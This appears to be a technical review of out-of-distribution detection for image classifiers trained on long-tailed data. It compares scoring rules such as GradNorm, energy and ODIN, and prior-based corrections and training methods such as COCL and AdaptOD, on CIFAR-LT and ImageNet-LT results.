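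*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning* (Miao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) measured how much harder tail classes are to separate from unfamiliar images than head classes, by testing head and tail images separately against the same six unfamiliar datasets. The table shows the results for outlier exposure.

| Training data | Familiar images | AUROC | FPR95 |
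|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | Head | 95.97 | 20.57 |
| CIFAR-10-LT | Tail | 82.60 | 72.10 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | Head | 84.42 | 70.17 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | Tail | 64.08 | 92.48 |

FPR95 values in this literature aren't always comparable, because papers differ on which images they treat as the positive class. For outlier exposure on CIFAR-10-LT, Wang and colleagues report 34.65% with unfamiliar images as positive, while Miao and colleagues report 53.19% with familiar images as positive. Their AUROC values are practically the same (89.77% and 89.76%). The main CIFAR table of Liu, Fu and colleagues mixes both kinds of FPR95 in one column, so a lower number there doesn't always mean a better detector.

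### Why few examples cause both errors

A classifier's output depends on how well the image fits each class and on how common each class was in training. For an ideal classifier, Bayes' rule gives

$$p_j = \frac{\pi_j\,q_j}{\sum_k \pi_k\,q_k},$$

where $\pi_j$ is the class prior, the share of the training data in class $j$, and $q_j$ is the probability of seeing such an image in that class. Take two classes with 5,000 and 50 training images.

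| Image | Output after balanced training | Output after long-tailed training |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times as likely in the tail class as in the head class | 99% tail | 50% tail, 50% head |
| Equally likely in both | 50% tail, 50% head | 99% head |

The first image clearly belongs to the tail class, but the classifier is as uncertain as it could be. The second image contains no evidence for either class, as an unfamiliar object might, yet the classifier confidently assigns it to the head class. Softmax confidence would therefore rank the two images in the wrong order. Real networks only approximate this rule, and they aren't trained to follow it on unfamiliar images.

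The energy score has a similar problem. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* derives a lower average energy score for minority-class images than for majority-class images.

The features are affected too. Wang and colleagues plotted the feature vectors of 100 test images from each CIFAR-10 class together with those of 100 unfamiliar images. In a network trained on the balanced data, the unfamiliar images lay apart from all ten classes. In a network trained on CIFAR-10-LT, they overlapped heavily with tail classes such as horse and ship, while airplane, automobile and bird stayed well separated. Horses were separable in the first network, so the overlap isn't simply a property of horse pictures. But both networks were trained with outlier exposure, and the second also saw far fewer images.

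Wang and colleagues suggest that the network makes low-confidence predictions on tail images because it has seen so few of them, which makes these images resemble unfamiliar ones. *MARVEL* (2026), a paper on long-tailed detection in medical images, also says that detectors treat a shortage of data as real unfamiliarity.

Distance scores also have this problem, because they need training images to describe each class. The error in a class mean computed from $n$ images multiplies the expected squared distance of a new image from that mean by $1 + 1/n$. For 500 images the increase is 0.2%, but for the five images in the smallest class of CIFAR-100-LT it is 20%. The nearest-neighbor score that Sun and colleagues used for CIFAR-100 uses the distance to the 200th neighbor, which for an image from that five-image class must belong to another class.

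Covariance estimates are even less reliable for tail classes, which often have far fewer images than the network has features. In *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?* (Peng, Chen and Gu, 2026), the Mahalanobis distance with a separate covariance matrix for each class had an AUROC of 46.49% on one CIFAR-10-LT network, worse than guessing. Sharing one matrix between the classes didn't help by itself (45.39%), but also normalizing the features to equal length raised AUROC to 85.67%.

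### Unmodified scores as the imbalance grows

Jiang and colleagues trained ResNet-101 networks on ImageNet samples with tail indices from 2 to 8 and tested them on iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. The results are averages over the four datasets.

| Score | AUROC, index 2 | AUROC, index 5 | AUROC, index 8 | FPR95, index 2 | FPR95, index 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 66.44 | 65.89 | 60.03 | 87.95 | 95.44 |
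| ODIN | 64.42 | 66.26 | 60.69 | 88.21 | 95.52 |
| Energy | 62.12 | 64.68 | 59.93 | 89.65 | 95.30 |
| Mahalanobis | 54.34 | 53.41 | 55.55 | 92.77 | 92.78 |
| DICE | 66.28 | 70.00 | 71.31 | 79.42 | 76.11 |
| GradNorm | 68.46 | 71.91 | 71.26 | 77.84 | 80.45 |

At index 8, the FPR95 of softmax confidence, ODIN and energy was about 95%, which is no better than guessing. GradNorm's AUROC rose by almost three percentage points between index 2 and index 8, but its FPR95 got worse by almost three points.

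The rise in AUROC does not recur when the training data are resampled. Jiang and colleagues also drew ten training sets for each of the two extreme indices. The results below are their means, averaged over the four unfamiliar datasets.

| Score | AUROC, index 2 | AUROC, index 8 | FPR95, index 2 | FPR95, index 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 64.0 | 59.5 | 90.3 | 94.0 |
| ODIN | 63.7 | 56.4 | 89.9 | 96.0 |
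| Energy | 62.6 | 53.8 | 90.4 | 97.3 |
| GradNorm | 74.0 | 72.4 | 72.1 | 75.6 |

GradNorm's AUROC now falls by 1.6 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for softmax confidence and 8.8 for energy. The earlier rise started from an unusually low value. On iNaturalist, GradNorm's AUROC at index 2 was 75.82% in the first experiment but averaged 83.66% over the ten samples, with a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. GradNorm is still the best of these four scores at both levels of imbalance, and its AUROC is the most stable, but its FPR95 rises by 3.5 points, almost as much as softmax confidence's 3.7.

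These experiments may not isolate the effect of imbalance, because the training sets may also have shrunk as imbalance increased. Jiang and colleagues don't report how many images each set contained. ImageNet has only about 1,300 images per class, so a steeper curve can't make the head classes much larger and has to shrink the others. Suppose 1,000 classes lie at evenly spaced positions between 1 and 2, and the largest has 1,280 images. The training set then has about 480,000 images at index 2 but only 160,000 at index 8. These positions are hypothetical, but a similar reduction in the real experiment would explain part of the decline.

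To control for dataset size, Jiang and colleagues compared the index-8 sample with a balanced ImageNet sample containing the same number of images. Softmax confidence, ODIN, energy and GradNorm all did better when the classifier was trained on the balanced sample. Imbalance therefore harms detection even when dataset size is held constant, including with GradNorm. To measure how the harm grows, an experiment would have to keep the total number of images fixed at every tail index.

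### GradNorm on head and tail classes

Jiang and colleagues also tested GradNorm separately on familiar test images from head, middle and tail classes. Head classes had more than 100 images in the index-8 training set, middle classes had 20 to 100, and tail classes had fewer than 20.

| Unfamiliar dataset | AUROC, head | AUROC, tail | FPR95, head | FPR95, tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 82.68 | 82.51 | 66.48 | 75.77 |
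| SUN | 73.13 | 75.13 | 73.18 | 80.78 |
| Places | 68.86 | 71.64 | 82.66 | 88.85 |
| Textures | 51.61 | 58.62 | 83.59 | 86.62 |

On iNaturalist, AUROC was almost the same for head and tail classes, but FPR95 was more than nine percentage points worse for tail classes. On the other three datasets, tail classes had a higher AUROC than head classes but still had a worse FPR95.

The two measures can disagree because FPR95 depends mainly on the lowest-scoring familiar images. Suppose ten unfamiliar images score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10.

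| Group | Familiar scores | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 9.5, 8.5, 8.5, 8.5, 7.5 | 80% | 30% |
| Tail | 10.5, 10.5, 9.5, 7.5, 4.5 | 80% | 60% |

In each group, images score higher than unfamiliar images in 40 of 50 comparisons. But the tail scores are more spread out, so a threshold low enough to accept the lowest-scoring tail image also accepts six unfamiliar images, compared with three for the other group. The ImageNet results suggest a similar pattern, with many tail images scoring high and a minority scoring very low. Jiang and colleagues conclude that GradNorm confuses tail classes with unfamiliar images. This is true of the low-scoring minority, but the AUROC values don't support it for tail images in general.

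Each group also had its own threshold, set to accept 95% of that group. The 75.77% is therefore the share of iNaturalist images accepted when the threshold keeps 95% of tail images. With all groups together, FPR95 was 72.19%, between the values for head and tail. A shared threshold thus accepts more than 95% of head images and less than 95% of tail images, but the published figures don't show how much less.

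### Is the gradient responsible for GradNorm's stability?

Jiang and colleagues attribute GradNorm's relative stability to its use of gradients. As a control, they used the divergence between a uniform distribution and the softmax output as the score, without taking its gradient. Its average AUROC fell from 62.04% at index 2 to 60.03% at index 8, and its FPR95 rose from 89.99% to 95.32%. They took these results as confirmation of their explanation.

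The control can't support that conclusion because it drops the feature factor $U$ along with the gradient, as did the earlier comparison by Huang and colleagues. The difference could therefore come from the size of the features.

The control also replaces the output factor $V$ with a different measure of the output. Written in terms of the logits, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p) = \log\sum_j e^{f_j} - \frac{1}{C}\sum_j f_j - \log C .$$

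The divergence equals the energy score minus the average logit and a constant. If the average logit varies little between images, the divergence ranks them almost exactly as energy does. That seems to have happened here, which would make the control in effect a second test of energy. The average AUROCs of the two scores differed by at most 0.14 percentage points at any tail index.

DICE's results are evidence against the gradient explanation. It computes no gradients, yet its AUROC rose from 66.28% to 71.31% in the same experiment, and its FPR95 improved, while GradNorm's got worse. Jiang and colleagues did not include DICE in the ten-sample test, so its advantage could be partly luck.

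Either factor of GradNorm could explain its stability. With 1,000 classes, $V$ hardly changes when the classifier splits its probability between two of them, so a tail image can still score well when the classifier gives half the probability to a head class. The feature factor, $U$, may also help. In several networks trained on long-tailed CIFAR data, Peng and colleagues found that feature vectors were 1.13 to 1.49 times as long for tail classes as for head classes. If $V$ is 1.7 for a head image and 1.3 for a tail image, but $U$ is 1.3 times as large for the tail image, the two GradNorm scores are nearly equal.

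GradNorm did very badly on imbalanced CIFAR data. When Jiang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on an imbalanced CIFAR-10 and used CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, AUROC was 29.21% for GradNorm and 83.61% for energy. With the datasets swapped, GradNorm scored 34.89% and energy 70.89%. Imbalance may not be the main cause, since GradNorm was already close to chance on the balanced CIFAR-10 networks in OpenOOD. But these results rule out the general claim that GradNorm is robust on long-tailed data.

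A better control would report $U$, $V$ and their product by class group. If $V$ is stable across groups by itself, the features aren't needed to explain the result. If only the product is stable, the features compensate for lower confidence on tail classes.

### How a 5% rejection rate can hide a 25% one

A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images can still reject a large share of those from rare classes. If a detector receives 10,000 familiar images in the proportions expected in use, this threshold rejects 500 of them, and many of those 500 can come from rare classes.

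| Class group | Images | Rejected | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 6,000 | 100 | 1.7% |
| Middle | 3,000 | 150 | 5% |
| Tail | 1,000 | 250 | 25% |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |

The overall false-alarm rate is the intended 5%, but the detector rejects a quarter of the tail images. These images are a tenth of the total and account for half of all false alarms.

The threshold also depends on the mix of images used to set it. On a balanced test set with equal numbers from the three groups, the same threshold would reject 10.6% of familiar images. Lowering the threshold until it rejects only 5% would mean accepting more tail images but also more unfamiliar ones. On long-tailed data, this lower threshold would reject fewer than 5% of familiar images overall. Published FPR95 values for long-tailed training mostly come from balanced test sets, so they don't describe a detector whose threshold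 was set on long-tailed data.

A user should therefore set the threshold on images in the proportions expected in use, then check the rejection rate for each class. The measured rate is unreliable when a class has few images. With 50 test images from a class and a true rejection rate of 5%, we would expect two or three rejections, but none or six would not be surprising, so very rare classes have to be grouped. Recording which labels the accepted unfamiliar images get also helps, because a concentration in the head classes reveals the second error.

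Another option is to set a separate threshold for each class. Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this for mouse liver tissue in *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*, because Mahalanobis scores differed strongly between healthy tissue and the known kinds of damage. Their system classified only 0.35% of healthy tissue as damaged and 0.16% of damaged tissue as healthy. They averaged the second rate over the types of damage, so that good results on common types couldn't mask failures on rare ones.

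Class thresholds have two weaknesses on long-tailed data. The detector has to choose the threshold by the predicted class, so a tail image that the classifier mistakes for a head class gets the head class's threshold. A class with 20 held-out images also gives a poor estimate of where its lowest 5% of scores begins, because the estimate depends on one or two images.

The harm done by rejecting a tail image depends on whether the classifier would have labeled it correctly. Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2025) note that long-tailed training often leads to low accuracy on tail classes as well as poor detection, in *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Miao and colleagues report 44.00% accuracy overall but 7.65% on tail classes for a network trained with outlier exposure on a long-tailed ImageNet. Such a network would probably have mislabeled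 most of the tail images that the detector rejects, so sending them to a person may be better. Users can check this by measuring the network's accuracy on those rejected images.

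## Correcting for long-tailed training data

Methods that correct for long-tailed data can change the score or the training. Jiang and colleagues changed only the score, replacing its uniform distribution with the class prior, which requires no retraining or outlier images. Methods that change the training can improve detection more, but the main ones all use a large extra set of outlier images.

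### The class-prior argument

Softmax confidence and GradNorm's output factor $V$ are both lowest when the classifier gives every class the same probability. Jiang and colleagues argue that this is the wrong reference point after long-tailed training. They assume that an unfamiliar image $x$ is statistically independent of the known labels, so that seeing the image doesn't change the probability of any label $j$:

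$$P(j\mid x) = \frac{P(j)\,P(x)}{P(x)} = P(j) = \pi_j ,$$

where $\pi_j$ is the class prior. They then equate this probability with the softmax output. An unfamiliar image should therefore get the output $\pi$, which is uniform only if the training data were balanced.

The independence assumption is plausible when an unfamiliar image is unrelated to every known class. It remains plausible even if the unfamiliar images share a style with the training images, as handwritten digits and small gray pictures of clothing do, because the style is not evidence for any label. It is much less plausible for a wolf shown to a classifier of dogs and trucks, because the picture is evidence for "dog" over "truck".

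The step from the probability to the softmax output is even weaker. Training fits the output to the labels of known images, and the loss doesn't constrain it for other kinds of images. Jiang and colleagues justify the step by saying that softmax turns predictions into conditional probabilities, but softmax guarantees only that the outputs are positive and sum to one. If the step held exactly, all unfamiliar images would get the same output and detection would be nearly perfect, but on their most imbalanced ImageNet sample, the best corrected score had an average AUROC of 77.73%.

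By Bayes' rule, an ideal classifier outputs the class prior for an image that is equally likely in every known class, so this reasoning applies only to unfamiliar images that resemble no class in particular.

The outputs might also match the prior only on average. Miao and colleagues found that the average output for unfamiliar images leaned toward the head classes in networks trained on long-tailed CIFAR data, but a detector has to judge one image at a time. Suppose the prior for three classes is 80%, 15% and 5%, and a network assigns 80 of 100 unfamiliar images to the first class, 15 to the second and 5 to the third, each with complete certainty. The average output then equals the prior, even though no single output is close to it.

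### Corrected GradNorm

To correct GradNorm, Jiang and colleagues put the prior in place of the uniform distribution in the divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p) = \sum_j \pi_j\log\frac{\pi_j}{p_j} .$$

This is a cross-entropy loss with target $\pi_j$, apart from a constant, so its slope for the weight $W_{ij}$ is $h_i\,(p_j-\pi_j)$. Adding up the absolute values gives

$$S(x) = U\sum_j |p_j-\pi_j| .$$

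Corrected GradNorm still needs only one forward pass and has no settings to tune. With balanced classes it is identical to the original. The class prior comes from counting the training labels. If the labels are no longer available, the average softmax output over the training images works about as well. On a ResNet-50, Jiang and colleagues got an average FPR95 of 67.5% with this average and 67.6% with the counts.

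The following outputs show the effect for a prior of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. All four hypothetical images have the same $U$, so their scores differ only because of the output factor.

| Image | Output | Factor with uniform distribution | Factor with class prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar, output equal to the prior | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Tail class | 0.30, 0.20, 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Head class | 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | 1.27 | 0.34 |
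| Unfamiliar, output less like the prior | 0.50, 0.35, 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.60 |

Ordinary GradNorm wrongly ranks the first unfamiliar image above the tail image. The correction puts that unfamiliar image below both known images, but it also lowers the head image's score from 1.27 to 0.34, and the second unfamiliar image now scores higher than the head image.

The loss for head classes follows from the formula. An image that the network assigns to class $j$ with complete certainty gets a factor of $2(1-\pi_j)$, which is 0.40 for the head class here and 1.90 for the tail class. In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 unfamiliar images went to the two rarer classes. If $U$ were equal, those 20 would score higher than every head-class image that the network recognized with certainty.

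With 1,000 classes, even the largest usually makes up a small share of the data, so this limit hardly matters. Images from head classes can still get lower scores if the network spreads part of its probability over other head classes, because the output then resembles the prior.

### Gains for the tail and losses for the head

Jiang and colleagues' ImageNet results at tail index 8 show the same trade-off, though not on every unfamiliar dataset. The table gives AUROC.

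| Unfamiliar dataset | Head, GradNorm | Head, corrected | Tail, GradNorm | Tail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 82.68 | 87.56 | 82.51 | 93.38 |
| SUN | 73.13 | 68.13 | 75.13 | 81.82 |
| Places | 68.86 | 61.71 | 71.64 | 78.51 |
| Textures | 51.61 | 52.56 | 58.62 | 69.40 |

On Places, AUROC rose by 6.9 percentage points for tail classes and fell by 7.2 for head classes. FPR95, for which lower is better, improved from 88.85% to 80.98% for the tail and worsened from 82.66% to 88.02% for the head. On iNaturalist both groups improved, which suggests that the network's outputs for plants and animals differ from the prior in a way that those for scenes do not.

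Whether the correction helps overall depends on the mix of familiar images. On the balanced test set, overall AUROC on Places rose from 70.67% to 72.36%. Overall AUROC is the average of the group values weighted by group size, so it would instead fall from 70.1% to 66.5% if 60% of the familiar images came from head classes, 30% from middle classes and 10% from tail classes. The correction could therefore make detection less accurate for a user whose incoming images are as long-tailed as the training data.

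### Reweighted energy and ODIN

The energy score and ODIN contain no uniform distribution to replace. Jiang and colleagues multiply them by a weight based on the cosine similarity between the output and the prior:

$$w(x) = 1-\frac{\sum_j p_j\,\pi_j}{\lVert p\rVert_2\,\lVert \pi\rVert_2} .$$

The corrected scores are

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = w(x)\,\log\sum_j e^{f_j}, \qquad S_{\text{ODIN}}(x) = w(x)\,\max_j p_j(x;T) .$$

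The published energy formula has an extra minus sign, which would reverse the ranking under the paper's own decision rule. The version above requires a positive energy score, because a larger weight would make a negative score lower.

In the three-class example, the weight is 0 for the unfamiliar image whose output equals the prior, 0.41 for the tail image and 0.01 for the head image. Reweighting can therefore hurt head classes even more than the GradNorm correction does.

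For softmax confidence, the corrected score is $\max_j(p_j-\pi_j)$, which subtracts the prior $\pi_j$ from each class probability $p_j$ before taking the maximum. The table shows results for a ResNet-101 trained at tail index 8, averaged over the four unfamiliar datasets.

| Score | AUROC, original | AUROC, corrected | FPR95, original | FPR95, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, prior subtracted | 60.03 | 60.71 | 95.44 | 94.48 |
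| ODIN, reweighted | 60.69 | 77.73 | 95.52 | 72.72 |
| Energy, reweighted | 59.93 | 73.02 | 95.30 | 78.75 |
| GradNorm, prior in place of uniform | 71.26 | 76.05 | 80.45 | 70.12 |

ODIN contributes almost nothing to reweighted ODIN, which looks like the best score by AUROC. At the temperature of 1,000 that Jiang and colleagues used, ODIN's scores for 1,000 classes all lie within a few percent of 0.001, while the weight varies much more. Using the weight alone as the score gave an average AUROC of 77.65% and an FPR95 of 72.66%, practically the same as reweighted ODIN.

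The corrections are better used separately. When Jiang and colleagues added the cosine weight to GradNorm after replacing the uniform distribution, average FPR95 rose from 70.12% to 89.89%, worse than with no correction.

Bayes' rule suggests dividing by the prior instead of subtracting it. Jiang and colleagues also tried this, using the score $\max_j(p_j/\pi_j)$. Compared with plain softmax confidence, this score raised AUROC from 63.95% to 81.76% on iNaturalist but lowered it from 66.60% to 57.80% on SUN.

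Some scores should keep a uniform class prior even when the training data is long-tailed. *CONJNORM* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2024) estimates the density of known images around a feature vector by summing one density per class with equal weights. Weighting each class by its prior would describe long-tailed training data more faithfully, but it would also lower the density around images from tail classes and make them look less familiar.

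### Ten resampled training sets

The ImageNet results so far come from a single training set at tail index 8. On iNaturalist, corrected GradNorm lowered FPR95 from 72.19% to 43.87%. Over the ten resampled training sets at the same tail index, mean FPR95 fell only from 68.73% to 61.93%. The table shows FPR95 for all four unfamiliar datasets.

| Unfamiliar dataset | One sample, GradNorm | One sample, corrected | Ten samples, GradNorm | Ten samples, corrected |
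|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 72.19 | 43.87 | 68.73 | 61.93 |
| SUN | 78.10 | 73.53 | 70.39 | 62.66 |
| Places | 86.58 | 83.29 | 83.39 | 77.35 |
| Textures | 84.95 | 79.80 | 79.80 | 76.80 |
| Average | 80.45 | 70.12 | 75.6 | 69.7 |

The correction still helps on all four datasets, but the average gain is 5.9 percentage points instead of 10.3. The gain also varies less between datasets, and on SUN and Places it is larger with ten samples than with one.

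The cosine weight, used alone as a score, did far worse after resampling. Its AUROC on iNaturalist fell from 89.81% on the first sample to a mean of 71.99% on the ten new ones, and its FPR95 rose from 51.42% to 84.29%. Its mean AUROC across the four datasets was 65.5%, compared with 72.4% for ordinary GradNorm. Reweighted ODIN probably has the same weakness because it is almost the same score, but Jiang and colleagues didn't include it in the resampling test.

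The spread of the ten results is uncertain. Jiang and colleagues label their plus-or-minus values as standard errors, including 13.22 for the cosine score's FPR95 on iNaturalist. But ten percentages with that FPR95's mean of 84.29% can't have a standard error above about 12.1, even if every result is 0% or 100%. The 13.22 is therefore most likely a standard deviation, and the other values may be too. If so, the standard deviation of GradNorm's AUROC on iNaturalist at index 2 is 0.9 percentage points rather than 2.9.

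The first training set was unusual. Its corrected FPR95 of 43.87% is 2.5 standard deviations below the mean of the ten new sets if the reported 2.26 is a standard error, and eight below if it is a standard deviation. The new sets had randomly chosen tail classes, so the difference may come from which classes were rare.

The correction helps less when the imbalance is milder. At index 2, GradNorm's average FPR95 over ten samples fell only from 72.1% to 71.6%. On the full, roughly balanced ImageNet training set, reweighting changed the average FPR95 of energy and ODIN by less than 0.3 percentage points, so the corrections do little harm when the data is already balanced.

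### Where the score corrections fail

The corrections can't fix a score that fails for another reason. For a ResNet-50 trained on an imbalanced CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, the correction raised GradNorm's AUROC from 29.21% to 40.62%, still worse than guessing. With the datasets swapped, it rose from 34.89% to 35.72%. If $U$ tends to be larger for unfamiliar images, changing the output factor doesn't solve that problem. Reweighting improved the energy score slightly in both cases, but subtracting the prior lowered the AUROC of softmax confidence on the imbalanced CIFAR-10 from 81.76% to 74.75%.

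The results also vary with the network. On a ResNet-50 trained at index 8, reweighting lowered ODIN's AUROC from 72.57% to 68.25% on SUN and from 70.85% to 65.69% on Places, though it had raised both on the ResNet-101. Corrected GradNorm was steadier, improving average FPR95 from 76.59% to 72.20% on MobileNet, a small network for mobile devices. On a ResNet-50 trained with LDAM, a loss that enforces a wider margin for rare classes, it improved FPR95 from 71.10% to 64.18%.

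### Pushing tail classes away from outliers: PASCL

The training methods build on outlier exposure and need images from outside the known classes. For CIFAR10-LT and CIFAR100-LT, researchers take these from a collection of 80 million tiny images. For ImageNet-LT, they use 517,711 images from 500 other classes. The test images come from six datasets for CIFAR and from 1,000 further classes for ImageNet.

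PASCL, the method of Wang and colleagues, adds a contrastive loss to outlier exposure. For a tail image with normalized features $z$, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\log\frac{e^{z\cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a\in A}e^{z\cdot z_a/\tau}},$$

where $P$ contains the other images of the same tail class, $A$ contains all other tail images and the outliers, and $\tau$ is a temperature. The loss falls as the image moves toward its own class and away from everything else in $A$. Head images take no part, because they are already easy to separate and would dominate the loss. The loss doesn't pull outliers toward each other either, since they may show quite different things.

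A second training stage improves the predicted labels. Wang and colleagues freeze the shared layers and train a separate copy of the normalization and classification layers on known images only, with a loss that compensates for class frequency. Each test image then passes through the network twice, once for the OOD score and once for the label.

PASCL improves classification more than detection. On CIFAR10-LT, AUROC rose from 89.77% to 90.99% and accuracy from 73.84% to 77.08%. On CIFAR100-LT, accuracy rose from 39.04% to 43.10%, but AUROC rose only from 72.91% to 73.32%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with six training runs.

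### Giving outliers their own class

Miao and colleagues add one more class to the classifier and train it on the outliers. The probability of this class measures unfamiliarity, so its sign needs flipping before comparison with other scores. Their method, calibrated outlier class learning (COCL), then adds three parts:

- A learned central point for each tail class attracts the images of that class and repels outliers.
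- A second loss keeps outliers closer to each other than to randomly chosen head images, by a set margin.
- At test time, the method subtracts $\tau\log\pi_j$ from the logit of each known class and leaves the outlier logit unchanged.

The last part counteracts the class prior directly. In CIFAR10-LT, the largest class has about 40% of the images and the smallest 0.4%. If $\tau$ is 1, the subtraction raises their logits by 0.9 and 5.5 respectively. This makes a tail image much less likely to be assigned to the outlier class, but has little effect on an unfamiliar image whose logits favor a head class.

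The logit adjustment accounts for much of the improvement on CIFAR10-LT. With the outlier class alone, the AUROC was 89.91%. Adding only the logit adjustment raised it to 92.06%, adding only the two losses raised it to 91.74%, and adding the adjustment and the losses together raised it to 93.28%.

COCL improved results on tail classes without worsening them on head classes. Compared with outlier exposure on CIFAR10-LT, AUROC rose from 82.60% to 91.91% for tail classes and from 95.97% to 96.34% for head classes. On ImageNet-LT, accuracy on tail classes rose from 7.65% to 28.05%. But COCL didn't help when the unfamiliar data closely resembled the known data. With CIFAR100-LT as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, its AUROC was 62.05%, against 62.60% for outlier exposure.

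### Correcting the detector during training

Liu and colleagues attach a separate output to the classifier that estimates the probability that an image is familiar. They show that the same probability under balanced data equals this estimate times a correction factor:

$$\beta(x) = \sum_j \gamma_j(x)\,\frac{p_j}{\pi_j},$$

where $\gamma_j(x)$ accounts for the difference between the balanced and imbalanced data within a class. If $\gamma_j$ is simply $1/C$, the factor is 1 for the unfamiliar image whose output equals the prior in the three-class example, 3.90 for the tail image and 0.52 for the head image. The tail gains and the head loses again.

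During training, the method makes the loss stricter for tail images and for outliers that the classifier assigns to head classes. To reach the same loss, the detector must give the tail images higher scores and these outliers lower ones. The network also learns $\gamma_j(x)$ and assigns larger values to head images, which offsets their loss. At test time, the detector's output is the score, and the correction factor is no longer needed.

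Most of the gain came from learning $\gamma$. On CIFAR10-LT, a value learned for each image and class raised AUROC from 90.06% to 92.23%, while a constant value lowered it to 89.75%. Applying the factor only at test time, with a constant $\gamma$, gave 90.34%.

The training correction raised COCL's AUROC slightly on CIFAR10-LT, from 93.28% to 93.55%, and more on ImageNet-LT, from 73.87% to 75.84%. It can also work with artificial outliers instead of real ones. Liu and colleagues reached an average AUROC of 79.5% this way on a MobileNet at tail index 8, compared with 76.6% for reweighted ODIN in the tests by Jiang and colleagues.

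### Adapting to unfamiliar images after deployment

The outliers used in training may differ from the unfamiliar images the classifier later receives. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalized Outlier Distribution Adaptation* (Miao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces AdaptOD, which keeps adjusting its score during use.

The first component is a training loss. For each class $j$, it divides each image's $e^{f_j}$ by the sum over the training batch, so that head and tail classes have the same total. It pushes the known images' share toward one and the outliers' share toward zero. A similar term gives every known image an equal total over the classes.

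The second component works at test time in four steps:

1. Average $e^{f_j}$ over the training outliers to get a starting profile $m_j$.
2. Compute $G(x)=\sum_j e^{f_j}$ for each new image.
3. If $G(x)$ is more than three standard deviations below the mean for known training images, treat the image as unfamiliar and include it in the running average $m_j$.
4. Score the image by
$$S(x)=\sum_j\frac{e^{f_j}}{1+m_j} .$$

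The correction gives less weight to classes that attract many unfamiliar images. Suppose the profile for three classes is 9, 1 and 0. An unfamiliar image with exponentials of 20, 2 and 1 has a $G$ of 23 and a corrected score of 4. A tail-class image with exponentials of 2, 2 and 12 has a lower $G$, 16, but a higher corrected score, 13.2.

The test-time component also works with other training methods, such as COCL, whose AUROC it raised from 78.25% to 79.81% on CIFAR100-LT and from 71.85% to 73.27% on ImageNet-LT. However, half of the images in the ImageNet-LT test were unfamiliar. The profile will adapt much more slowly if only one in a hundred is.

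### Using relations between images

Udayangani and colleagues start from a network pretrained on another large dataset. They adjust its normalization layers to the known images and outliers, then link each image to those with the most similar features (seven for the CIFAR datasets). A small graph network combines each image's features with those of its neighbors and learns to classify the result, using outlier exposure. At test time, the method builds a new graph from the incoming images and uses softmax confidence as the score.

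The table compares AUROC with results from the other methods.

| Method | CIFAR10-LT | CIFAR100-LT | ImageNet-LT | Needs besides outlier images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 89.76 | 73.52 | 68.33 | None |
| PASCL | 90.99 | 73.32 | 68.00 | A second training stage |
| COCL | 93.28 | 78.25 | 71.85 | None |
| COCL with the correction by Liu and colleagues | 93.55 | 78.50 | 75.84 | None |
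| AdaptOD | 94.69 | 81.93 | 74.32 | A stream of test images |
| Graph method | 97.43 | 85.09 | 74.76 | A pretrained network and large test batches |

The graph method's lead comes mostly from pretraining. A network with the same pretraining and a similar number of trainable weights, but no links between images, reached 96.73% on CIFAR10-LT and 83.83% on CIFAR100-LT. Adding the links raised these scores by 0.7 and 1.3 percentage points. On CIFAR100-LT, the links also raised tail accuracy from 44.13% to 51.17% but lowered head accuracy from 79.12% to 74.76%.

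The method also depends on seeing many test images at once. When Udayangani and colleagues processed CIFAR100-LT in batches of 512 instead of all together, AUROC dropped from 85.09% to 69.15%, below that of ordinary outlier exposure.

Small differences in the table mean little, especially for ImageNet-LT, where COCL's AUROC is 71.85% in its own paper, 73.87% when Liu and colleagues ran the public code, and 69.93% in the comparison by Udayangani and colleagues. With familiar inputs as the positive class for every method, FPR95 on CIFAR100-LT was 86.30% for outlier exposure, 79.38% for PASCL, 74.09% for COCL and 67.37% for AdaptOD, so even AdaptOD accepted about two thirds of the unfamiliar images.

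### The order in which to try the remedies

The score corrections come first because they take almost no effort. A user who already gets good results with GradNorm can replace $1/C$ with the class prior, and one who uses the energy score can try the cosine weight. The user can then check AUROC and the rejection rate for head, middle and tail classes, with familiar images in the proportions expected in use. If the head classes lose more than the tail classes gain in that mixture, the original score is better. The cosine weight needs testing on several kinds of unfamiliar image, and preferably with several resampled training sets.

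If the labeled training images are available, the next candidate is a distance score, because it needs no outliers or retraining. The normalized Mahalanobis distance with a shared covariance matrix did well in the CIFAR10-LT test by Peng, Chen and Gu, so it is the version to try, with the closest checks on the smallest classes.

If retraining is possible, a pretrained network is the best starting point. On CIFAR100-LT, pretraining followed by ordinary fine-tuning gave softmax confidence an AUROC of 79.04%, slightly above COCL without pretraining. The test is too easy if the pretraining data contained the supposedly unfamiliar classes, so the overlap is worth checking. When Udayangani and colleagues removed 153 classes related to CIFAR-10 from their pretraining data, AUROC on CIFAR10-LT fell only from 97.43% to 96.55%.

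If outlier images are available, the simplest addition is an outlier class with the logit adjustment. The test set should include both close lookalikes of the known classes and unfamiliar images that don't resemble the training outliers. Classification accuracy should also be checked for each class group. COCL's two extra losses and the correction by Liu and colleagues can then be added one at a time, with each tested over several training seeds because the remaining gains are often below one percentage point.

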